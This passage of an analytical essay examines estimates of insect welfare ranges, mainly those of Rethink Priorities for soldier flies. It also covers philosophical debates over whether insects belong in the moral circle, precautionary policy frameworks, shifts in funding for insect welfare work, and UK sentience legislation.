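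One of the team's two further adjustments was for the rate of experience. Some animals may fit more experience into a second than humans do, and one possible sign is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady to them. Jason Schukraft had estimated a 70% chance that there are morally relevant differences in the rate of experience, and a 40% chance that flicker speed roughly tracks them. Duffy multiplied these to get a 28% chance that flicker speed matters. For an animal that sees flicker at up to three times the human speed, this adjustment increases the range by 56%.

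The other adjustment was for the probability of sentience. Duffy started from the personal estimates that Davis, Waldhorn and Hurford had published in 2019, giving each equal weight. The program then raised or lowered this starting probability by comparing the animal's traits with those that can operate unconsciously in humans. The 2019 survey hadn't covered every farmed species, so soldier flies got the fruit fly's starting probability, salmon got the crab's, and silkworms, which are caterpillars, got the earthworm's.

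| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 47% |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 29% |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 8% |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 88% |

Rethink Priorities published the welfare ranges in the table in 2023. The ranges already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying them by the probability that flies are sentient counts it twice.

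The zeros are rounded. The bees' 5th percentile rounds to zero because of the neuron model, which has one ninth of the total weight and always produces values near zero for insects, so its results make up the bottom 5%. Without that model, the bees' 5th percentile is 0.006.

### A billion larvae

An invented example shows how the figures work. Suppose a reform spares a billion soldier fly larvae 10% of the negative half of their welfare range for 20 days. With the median estimate, the benefit is:

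0.013 × 0.10 × 20/365 × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 71,000 DALY-equivalents

The 95th percentile gives about 1.07 million and the 5th gives zero. Using the silkworm's median instead of the soldier fly's gives about 11,000.

A donor who wants to maximise expected benefit should use the mean. Duffy's mean for soldier flies is 0.044, which gives about 240,000 DALY-equivalents. This is more than three times the median because a minority of the simulations produce very wide ranges. The assumption that welfare ranges are symmetrical around neutral affects the estimate less. If nine tenths of a larva's range lay below neutral and the human range stayed symmetrical, the median estimate would rise from 71,000 to 128,000.

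The 10% is made up, and a real calculation would need to replace it. A welfare range is an estimate of how bad things could get for a larva, not of how bad hunger, crowding or a slow death actually is. Farm researchers still judge that mostly by death rates.

### "Toy models"

In June 2026, James Brobin argued in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* that effective altruists trust these numbers too much. He describes the three models in Fischer's *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), the book that grew out of the project, rather than the nine used for the 2023 figures. One gives every species the same welfare range, another uses neuron numbers and densities, and the third adds up 48 traits. Most of his objections apply to both methods.

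The change of method makes a large difference for insects. In 2023 Rethink Priorities left out the equality model because critics could accuse it of biasing the results in favour of animals. The book gives that model a weight of 10%, the neuron model 30% and the additive model 60%. If a soldier fly has a 29% chance of being sentient, the equality model alone adds about 0.03 to its mean, more than twice the 2023 median. The book's mean for soldier flies is 0.073, which makes the invented reform worth 400,000 DALY-equivalents.

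Brobin's first complaint is that an animal scores as if it lacked a trait when nobody has looked for that trait, so a low score may reflect a lack of research. This is probably one reason bees rank slightly above salmon, a result Fischer himself finds implausible. He let it stand because he saw no way to correct it that wasn't arbitrary.

Some critics think the gaps in the data make the estimates too high. The reviewers found very few studies showing that an animal lacks a trait, and many of the unstudied animals surely lack some. Rethink Priorities accepts that a discount of 25 to 50% might be fair for this reason, but not one of 90%. Its defence is weakened by how the scoring handles negative evidence. A "likely no" counts as up to a quarter of a trait and an "unknown" counts as zero, so in most of the models a study that fails to find a trait raises the animal's score.

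Brobin also objects to scoring traits as present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos both count as "social", although bonobos' social lives are surely far more complicated. Rethink Priorities agrees that this is a limitation. If reversal learning (dropping a habit that is no longer rewarded) were scored on ten levels and shrimp reached only the second, the estimates could change a lot. For most traits, though, the literature contains no such scale, and the team feared that inventing one for something like parental care would introduce a bias towards humans.

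Fischer replied under Brobin's post the next day and agreed with all the limitations. He noted that filling the gaps in the data would raise the estimates for flies and fish, while grading the traits would lower them. He called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He wrote that they make sense only alongside a more general argument that species differ little if hedonism is true, and a policy of not assuming differences that nobody can justify.

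So the small differences between species come partly from where Fischer puts the burden of proof. His earlier *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* argued that implying chickens and humans can have equal welfare at a given time would not discredit the project's assumptions. Hedonism makes this less strange, because much of what sets humans apart, such as the variety of their experiences, may not make their pains more intense. Fischer's burden of proof is easier to accept for chickens, whose brains share a basic plan with ours, than for flies. Nobody has found evidence that a fly's worst pain is ten thousand times weaker than a human's, but no existing method could detect such a difference.

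*Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly*, a post debated in 2024, raises a related worry. It identifies four decisions that each favoured animals, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Fischer replied that the important question is whether the decisions were wrong. He also pointed out that even a 20% credence that animals have no welfare range would not cut the estimates tenfold.

He is right, since it would cut them by only 20%. But this also shows that averaging several models is unlikely to produce a very low number. Vasco Grilo, who often writes about small animals on the EA Forum, compared it to asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60% choose the right answer and 20% choose each of the others, the average answer is 45.2. The children's votes carry no information about gravity, and Grilo suspects that the weights on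 the welfare models are nearly as arbitrary.

Rethink Priorities is more confident in some rough comparisons than in its point estimates. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of the human range, and a 60% chance that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates' ranges. A soldier fly with a thousandth of the human range would be consistent with both. Adjusted for a 29% chance of sentience, the hypothetical reform would be worth about 1,600 DALY-equivalents, far below the 71,000 from the published median.

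### Counting neurons

Many people first think of comparing brains by neuron count. A soldier fly has about 350,000 neurons and a human about 86 billion, so a simple ratio gives the fly a welfare range of 0.000004. On that figure, the reform for a billion larvae is worth 22 DALY-equivalents.

Grilo proposes a more flexible version, in which the welfare range (with the probability of sentience included) depends on a power of the neuron ratio:

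welfare range = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^exponent

With an exponent of 1 this is the simple ratio, and with an exponent of 0 every animal counts the same as a human. Grilo considers exponents from 0 to 2 reasonable. He found that an exponent of 0.188 reproduces the estimates in Fischer's book quite well, and it gives a soldier fly about 0.10. Brobin suggested that this may be because the additive model counts mental capacities, and having more capacities may require more neurons.

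The formula doesn't determine which exponent is right, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. An exponent of 0.5, for instance, gives the fly a weight of 0.002. Grilo has also used a compromise, the geometric mean of the simple neuron ratio and the 2023 estimate, which gives 0.00023, or about 1,300 DALY-equivalents for the invented reform.

There are good reasons not to use the simple ratio. Many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling, and neurons differ in size, firing rate and number of connections. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but most are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. Few people would conclude that elephants suffer three times as intensely. These objections are weaker when one brain has about 250,000 times as many neurons as another. Someone can reject the simple ratio and still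 expect a gap that large to matter somewhat.

In the 2023 estimates it hardly matters. Removing the neuron model raises Duffy's median for soldier flies only from 0.014 to 0.019.

### Other goods than pleasure

Many philosophers reject hedonism. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* considers the alternative view that friendship, knowledge, autonomy and meaningful work also make a life better in themselves. Flies presumably have none of these, so on this view humans have a wider welfare range than flies.

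Rethink Priorities thinks that rejecting hedonism might reduce its animal estimates by about two thirds, but not by much more, because pleasure and pain matter a lot on most other theories too. That would lower the soldier fly's median from 0.013 to about 0.004. A cut of this size follows if pleasure and pain make up a third of the human welfare range and the animal has none of the other goods. If they made up only a hundredth, the estimates would have to be cut a hundredfold, but that share seems too low, given how thoroughly severe pain can ruin the life of a person who has friends and interesting work.

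Unitarianism is also open to dispute. Someone might think a human's pain matters more than an equally intense pain in a fly. Rethink Priorities considers this view very hard to defend, but someone who holds it could still use the organization's estimates by applying a further discount.

### Adult flies and larvae

Farms kill soldier flies as larvae, but the figure of 0.013 was meant for adults. According to Duffy, Fischer chose adult bees and adult soldier flies as the edge cases for the method and added silkworms only to see what the method would imply for them.

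The silkworm figure may be a poor guide to how much to discount larvae, because much of the gap between silkworms and soldier flies comes from the earthworm's starting probability of sentience. Duffy's mean probability of sentience is 3.6 times higher for soldier flies than for silkworms, but her mean welfare range is only 2.4 times higher. If silkworms are sentient, their welfare range in the models therefore seems to be at least as wide as the flies'.

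The project team also compared young and adult insects of five farmed species. It found direct evidence on only 19 of nearly 150 relevant traits, and more of that evidence was for adults. The scores of young and adult insects differed by less than a factor of ten, though the team acknowledged that this resulted from its scoring system.

A soldier fly's brain grows from about 20,000 cells in the last larval stage to about 330,000 in the adult, but 87% of the adult's cells are in the optic lobes, which process vision. The rest of the adult brain has about 43,000 cells, roughly twice as many as the larva's whole brain. Some insects also remember as adults what they learned as larvae. The team thought adults probably have somewhat wider welfare ranges, since they must find mates and move through a more complicated world, but it saw no plausible argument that an adult matters 1,000 times more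 than a larva.

The method produces absurd results when applied to simple enough organisms. Grilo reported that one of the 2023 models, which counts only traits related to pleasure and pain, gives bacteria about 7% of the human welfare range if they are sentient. Fischer replied that the team never meant the models for organisms with an extremely low probability of sentience, and that the team has no precise cutoff for "extremely low". He has also said that the team now endorses only what is in the book, which gives no estimate for any larva.

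## 2024–2026: insects in the debate over who counts morally

Most people give a larva's welfare no weight at all, so they never consider how wide its welfare range is. Insects fall outside their moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts. In his 1981 book *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that altruism began among kin and neighbours and that reasoning widens it. People who justify their conduct to others have to appeal to more than their own interests, and Singer saw no principled reason to stop widening the circle before it included all sentient animals. In 2021 Jacy Reese Anthis and Eze Paez argued for expanding the circle as a long-term strategy. They reasoned that how well the far future goes may depend on whether the people who shape it care about every kind of sentient being, so changing attitudes now could do a lot of good.

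*Four reasons to help nearby insects*, on Magnus Vinding's website, suggests that small acts of care may make people readier to take tiny, unfamiliar minds seriously, and that disregarding insects may make it easier to excuse harming them. This is a guess about psychology, and drawing attention to insects could also backfire. In *Bugs* (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan used insects to argue that cows and pigs may not matter either.

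### Why insects might count

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, makes the case for including insects in his 2025 book *The Moral Circle*. At its simplest, the argument goes:

1. A sentient being matters morally for its own sake.
2. If there is a non-negligible chance that a being matters, people should give it some consideration when they decide how to act.
3. There is a non-negligible chance that insects are sentient.

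It follows that people should give insects some consideration. Someone could accept this and still spray mosquitoes, as long as they first asked whether the benefit was worth the possible harm.

Philosophers dispute the first premise. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of Sebo's book and two others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) point out that if everything is conscious, as panpsychists think, then either everything matters morally or being conscious isn't enough to matter morally. They also doubt that Sebo can mean one of his chapter titles, "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do", because a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to justify assuming that the harm will happen. This problem is less pressing for insects than for microbes, because hardly anyone who has reviewed the evidence on bees and flies puts the chance that these insects are sentient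 near one in a trillion.

In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) had earlier asked what happens when a utilitarian takes insects seriously. The title is a pun on the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which says that anyone who wants the greatest total happiness must prefer a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller, very happy one. Sebo replaced the barely happy people with ants. If the ants would feel more pleasure in total than the humans who could exist instead, a utilitarian should prefer the ants, other things being equal.

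Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept this in theory. In practice, he guesses that they won't have to prioritise creating insects any time soon. People know much more about how to give good lives to humans than to ants, and humanity's survival will probably determine how many beings of any kind can live well later. He still thinks people should consider insects much more than they do, for instance when clearing forests or expanding farms.

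### Ten quintillion insects

Matthew Adelstein, the blogger Beijer was answering, made a much stronger claim in the title of his September 2026 essay, *Insects Matter More Than People*. He had raised a similar idea with the philosopher Michael Huemer in a conversation that Caplan published as *Ethics and Insecticide*. There he used "rebugnant conclusion" for the view that the treatment of bugs is the most important moral priority, whereas Sebo's version of the conclusion is about which populations to create.

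The stronger claim comes from multiplying the number of insects by each one's capacity for good and bad experiences. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that about ten quintillion (10^19) insects are alive, the top of the range Rethink Priorities gave in 2019. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity, together they have as much as ten trillion humans, about 1,250 times the actual human population.

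One can also work backwards, to the weight per insect at which the two totals are equal:

break-even weight = number of humans ÷ number of insects

With 8 billion humans and 10^19 insects, humans outweigh insects in total only if the average insect's moral weight, after accounting for the chance that it feels nothing, is less than about one 1.25-billionth of a human's. With Adelstein's figure of 10^18 insects, from *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue In The World*, the threshold is one 125-millionth. Ants are a useful check because scientists have tried to count them. Milman reports an estimate of 20 quadrillion in *Saving the Tiny Empires*, or 2.5 million per human, so if each ant had a millionth of a human's moral weight, ants alone would outweigh humanity.

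Every published welfare range for a soldier fly is far above these thresholds. So is the simple neuron ratio, about one in 250,000, even after multiplying it by a one in ten chance of sentience. But Grilo's formula raises the neuron ratio to a power, and if a soldier fly represents the typical insect, humans outweigh all insects once the exponent exceeds about 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the count. Grilo considers both values reasonable. Insects therefore outweigh humans on most proposed methods, but not all.

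The EA Forum post *Insect Suffering Is The Biggest Issue And What To Do About It* counts insect deaths instead, starting from 600 billion a second. It treats each as 1/600,000 as bad as a human death, so the total is equivalent to a million painful human deaths a second. The post equates this with everyone in the world dying painfully about every three weeks, but at that rate eight billion deaths would take a little over two hours.

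*Insects are not moderately important*, another EA Forum post, argues that insects are so numerous that their suffering is either the most important thing in the world or doesn't matter at all. It would be a strange coincidence if each insect mattered just enough to make the total important but not overwhelming. The post compares this to Christianity, which can't be moderately important if heaven is infinitely good. The number of insects is finite, so the comparison is loose, but the point about coincidence is a good one. For the human and insect totals to be within a factor of ten of each other, the weight per insect would have to fall in a narrow band around one in a billion or one in a hundred million.

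A donor can still reasonably treat insects as a moderate priority, because nobody can help all ten quintillion. The donor's decision depends on how much suffering the next thousand dollars would prevent, which nobody knows for wild insects. It may not even be clear whether a change does more good or harm. Sebo gives the example of climate change, which might produce a world with more small animals and fewer large ones. If so, its net effect in the short term could depend mainly on whether those small animals' lives are worth living.

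### Down to bacteria

Sebo extends the same multiplication beyond insects, a step he calls "Pascal's bugging" after Pascal's mugging, which had already worried Hurford in 2019. A large enough population can dominate a utilitarian's calculations even if each member has only a minute chance of being sentient and would feel very little if it were. Sebo's candidates include nematodes (tiny worms such as *C. elegans*), microbes, and AI systems, whose future populations could also be vast.

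To quantify the biological part, Grilo multiplied population sizes by deliberately low estimates of welfare range. He got these estimates by setting most of Rethink Priorities' 2023 models to zero.

| Organisms | Number alive | Grilo's assumed chance of sentience | Maximum possible welfare gain, as a multiple of humanity's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 10^21 | 6.8% | 400 million |
| Protists | 10^27 | 0.46% | 18 trillion |
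| Bacteria | 10^30 | 0.46% | 4,700 trillion |

The 6.8% for nematodes comes from Rethink Priorities. Grilo calculated the 0.46% for bacteria as 6.8% of 6.8%, assuming that bacteria are to nematodes as nematodes are to humans. He calls this speculation and thinks the true welfare ranges of such organisms are much smaller than those used to produce the table. Fischer has rejected this use of the models altogether.

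Grilo nevertheless based his advice on the calculation. He guessed that soil microorganisms have bad lives on balance and that farmland holds fewer of them than the land it replaces. He therefore recommended a fund that helps people over charities for shrimps and other invertebrates, because he expected the fund to increase the area of farmland. He put the chance that shrinking these populations does any good at only about 50%. His top recommendation was research into whether such lives are good or bad, but he knew of no such project that he thought would be more cost-effective.

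When a method's advice depends on a guess about whether bacteria feel anything, that is a good reason to suspect the method. One remedy is to ignore extremely small probabilities, however much is at stake. Sebo mentions this option but would rather accept the strange conclusion, because human bias would make it look absurd even if it were true. Ignoring tiny probabilities might remove bacteria from the calculation, if the real chance that they feel anything is far below Grilo's 0.46%. Insects would remain, because a one in ten chance isn't tiny. Sebo draws a similar contrast between beings with a chance of sentience above 10% and beings with a chance of about one in a hundred million.

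Some critics reply that the low probabilities people give for insects are still too high. They argue that people who have to invent a small probability tend to pick 1% because they rarely deal with anything smaller, and that a properly chosen number would make insects negligible. The critics are probably right that people tend to pick 1%, but they have no independent way to find the proper number. They infer that 1% is too high from ordinary people's belief that insects don't matter, and many ordinary people have never considered the question.

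A different remedy is to deny that small benefits always add up. Lohmar (2025), writing in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, thinks we should obviously save a human life rather than benefit one animal with very little capacity for welfare, but finds it unclear whether we should still save the human however many such animals we could benefit instead. If we should, no number of ants could outweigh a person, and the break-even calculation would be irrelevant even if every ant were certainly sentient. But someone who holds that no number of small harms to insects can outweigh a human death needs to explain where the cutoff lies, and why a slightly more sensitive animal falls on the other side of it.

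### Common sense

Caplan rejects the reasoning because of what it implies. In 2016 he called bugs the most compelling objection to animal rights. Everyone kills insects by walking and by living in buildings, but he had never heard even a strict vegan condemn it. He then applied what he calls the Argument from Conscience: if even the morally scrupulous advocates of a view don't live by it, they probably don't believe it, and if they don't believe it, it is probably false. Having dismissed insects, he asked why we shouldn't also dismiss mice and rats, and then cows and pigs.

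Both steps are weak. Plenty of people sincerely believe they should give more to charity but don't, and advocates' private beliefs are poor evidence about what a cricket feels. One reader replied under the post that transport and construction also kill people, yet nobody concludes that we don't believe killing people is wrong. Another mentioned the Jains of India, who do try to avoid killing insects.

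Caplan has a better point against the animal rights group PETA, which claimed that all animals have a right to live free from unnecessary suffering but proposed judging the killing of insects case by case. Nobody would talk about killing people that way. If insects have the same rights as humans, driving across a country is mass killing, because cars hit so many of them. The inconsistency disappears if an insect counts for far less than a human, but anyone who argues this has to say how much less, and must again multiply that weight by the number of insects.

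Caplan returned to the subject on 28 September 2026 in *EA: The Good, the Bad, and the Buggy*. He recalled that people used to answer him by denying that bugs feel pain, and complained that many effective altruists now accept the conclusion he had meant as an absurdity. He also defended his method, saying that an argument is supposed to lead from obvious premises to a less obvious conclusion. If the conclusion is wildly implausible, he argued, we can be more confident that it is false than that all the premises are true. He wrote that "It's obvious. The end." is the right answer to a demand for arguments for the most basic moral premises.

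The next day, the philosopher Walter Veit called this "pseudo-philosophy" in his reply, *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (Veit, 2026). He objected that Caplan labels concern for animals extreme without showing what is extreme about it. He also pointed out that more and more researchers think bees are sentient, and that the British government has recognised shrimps as sentient.

Caplan is right that anyone can reject a premise of a valid argument because the conclusion is implausible, and Veit's facts about bees don't change that. Common sense helps him reject the claim that insects matter more than people, which conflicts with what nearly everyone believes, but it may not help him reject the claim that insects matter a little. According to *Caring about bugs isn't weird*, most entomologists, who know insects better than most of us, would rather kill fewer insects and use methods that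 aren't unpleasant for them. They regard this as ordinary decency, though they still think it important to experiment on insects and control their numbers.

Even the strong conclusion might be true, though it sounds absurd. Adelstein compares the intuition that insects don't matter to slave-owners' belief that slavery was permissible. The comparison shows that a confident intuition can be badly wrong when it suits the people who hold it, but self-interested people can also be right, so it doesn't show that this intuition is wrong. Intuitions about ten quintillion of anything are probably unreliable, but the weights that Adelstein multiplies by that number probably are too.

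### Precaution without a total

The 2022 review of insect pain used a framework that Jonathan Birch had developed for the British government. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch proposes a way to make policy without comparing totals. He calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. Birch considers it reckless or negligent to put a sentience candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions are proportionate. To decide what is proportionate, he would convene citizens' panels of 150 to 450 people, who would ask whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent.

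Birch classes all adult insects as sentience candidates because they all have a central complex, the brain structure that Barron and Klein emphasised. He classes larvae as "investigation priorities" instead because theirs isn't fully developed. He admits that this is a judgement call and that other experts could easily decide differently. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some leading theories of consciousness focus on connections across the brain rather than any one region. How larvae are classed matters a lot for insect farming because farms mostly kill larvae.

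The two reviewers' main complaint is that caution can justify opposite choices. If a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour, caution could mean saving the ants, in case they suffer more, or saving the neighbour until there is better evidence about ants. They also think Birch leaves the meaning of "proportionate" to committees that will favour their own species. Suppose a panel gave each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its chance of sentience and its degree of sentience. If insects had a 10% chance of being sentient, to a millionth of the human degree, they would have about a hundred representatives for every human one. One reviewer is tempted to conclude that humans don't deserve the priority they usually get, while the other would rather revise any principle that implies this.

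Birch does need to explain why human interests should dominate the panels, but a government can use his approach without that explanation. A panel can decide whether insect farms should put a finer plate in their grinders without knowing how many ants are worth a person. It would struggle with harder choices, such as whether to ban a pesticide that protects a staple crop, because it would then have to weigh insects against people.

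### Donors and ministers

The largest funder in effective altruism left insect welfare in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy distributed. In June the foundation announced that it would stop funding several small areas, including farmed invertebrates and wild animals, that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants. Moskovitz explained that he had limited attention as well as limited money. He thought someone might yet convince him to support insects rather than chickens, cows or pigs, but he had considered it for a long time and still wasn't persuaded. Good Ventures later relaxed some of its new limits, but its update didn't mention insects.

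According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, The Navigation Fund, a newer foundation, made a non-binding commitment to support through the end of 2026 the regular grantees that Open Philanthropy's farm animal programme had to drop. In answers to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, Rethink Priorities reported that this commitment covered its insect work but not its other work on invertebrates and wild animals. Scientists who study insect sentience had also lost grants, and the Arthropoda Foundation hadn't replaced all of those grants.

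The Navigation Fund planned to decide in late 2026 whether to continue into 2027. Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink Priorities: 2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, wrote that the group's animal welfare department expected to spend about $1.6 million in 2025 and could use another $2.2 million by the end of 2026. Only part of that money is for insect work, so a few donors' decisions can still greatly affect the field.

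Academic opinion moved the other way. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Birch and Sebo helped to launch in April 2024, states that there is "at least a realistic possibility" that insects are sentient, and that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility in decisions that affect them. Nearly 600 academics have signed it. Its wording is close to Birch's definition of a sentience candidate, and signing it commits them to much less than accepting Adelstein's arithmetic would.

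British law doesn't yet reflect this view. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 leaves insects out. Ministers can add more animals, but there is no standing process for deciding when the evidence is strong enough for them to consider doing so. On 8 January 2026 the Animal Sentience Committee, which advises the government under the Act, recommended creating one. It said that new evidence about certain groups and life stages of insects, including farmed ones, makes the need greater.

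On 26 November, 126 academics and professionals backed the committee in an open letter to two ministers at the environment department. Veit (2026) reproduced the letter in *Breaking News*. The first signatory was Andrew Crump, a co-author of the 2022 review of insect pain. The letter asks for a clear process for reviewing evidence, and for other animal welfare laws to cover the species that the Act already recognises, but it doesn't ask ministers to add insects to the Act. The Animal Welfare Act 2006 still excludes octopuses and crabs, and the law on animal experiments also excludes crabs, so insects could gain official recognition but very little protection.

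Four days later, Veit argued in *Where Does Sentience Begin?* (2026) that scientists should stop looking for a sharp line between sentient animals and the rest. There may be no such line in nature, but a statute has to list the animals it covers. If ministers added only adult insects, as Birch's classification would suggest, the Act would still not cover the trillions of larvae that farms kill each year.
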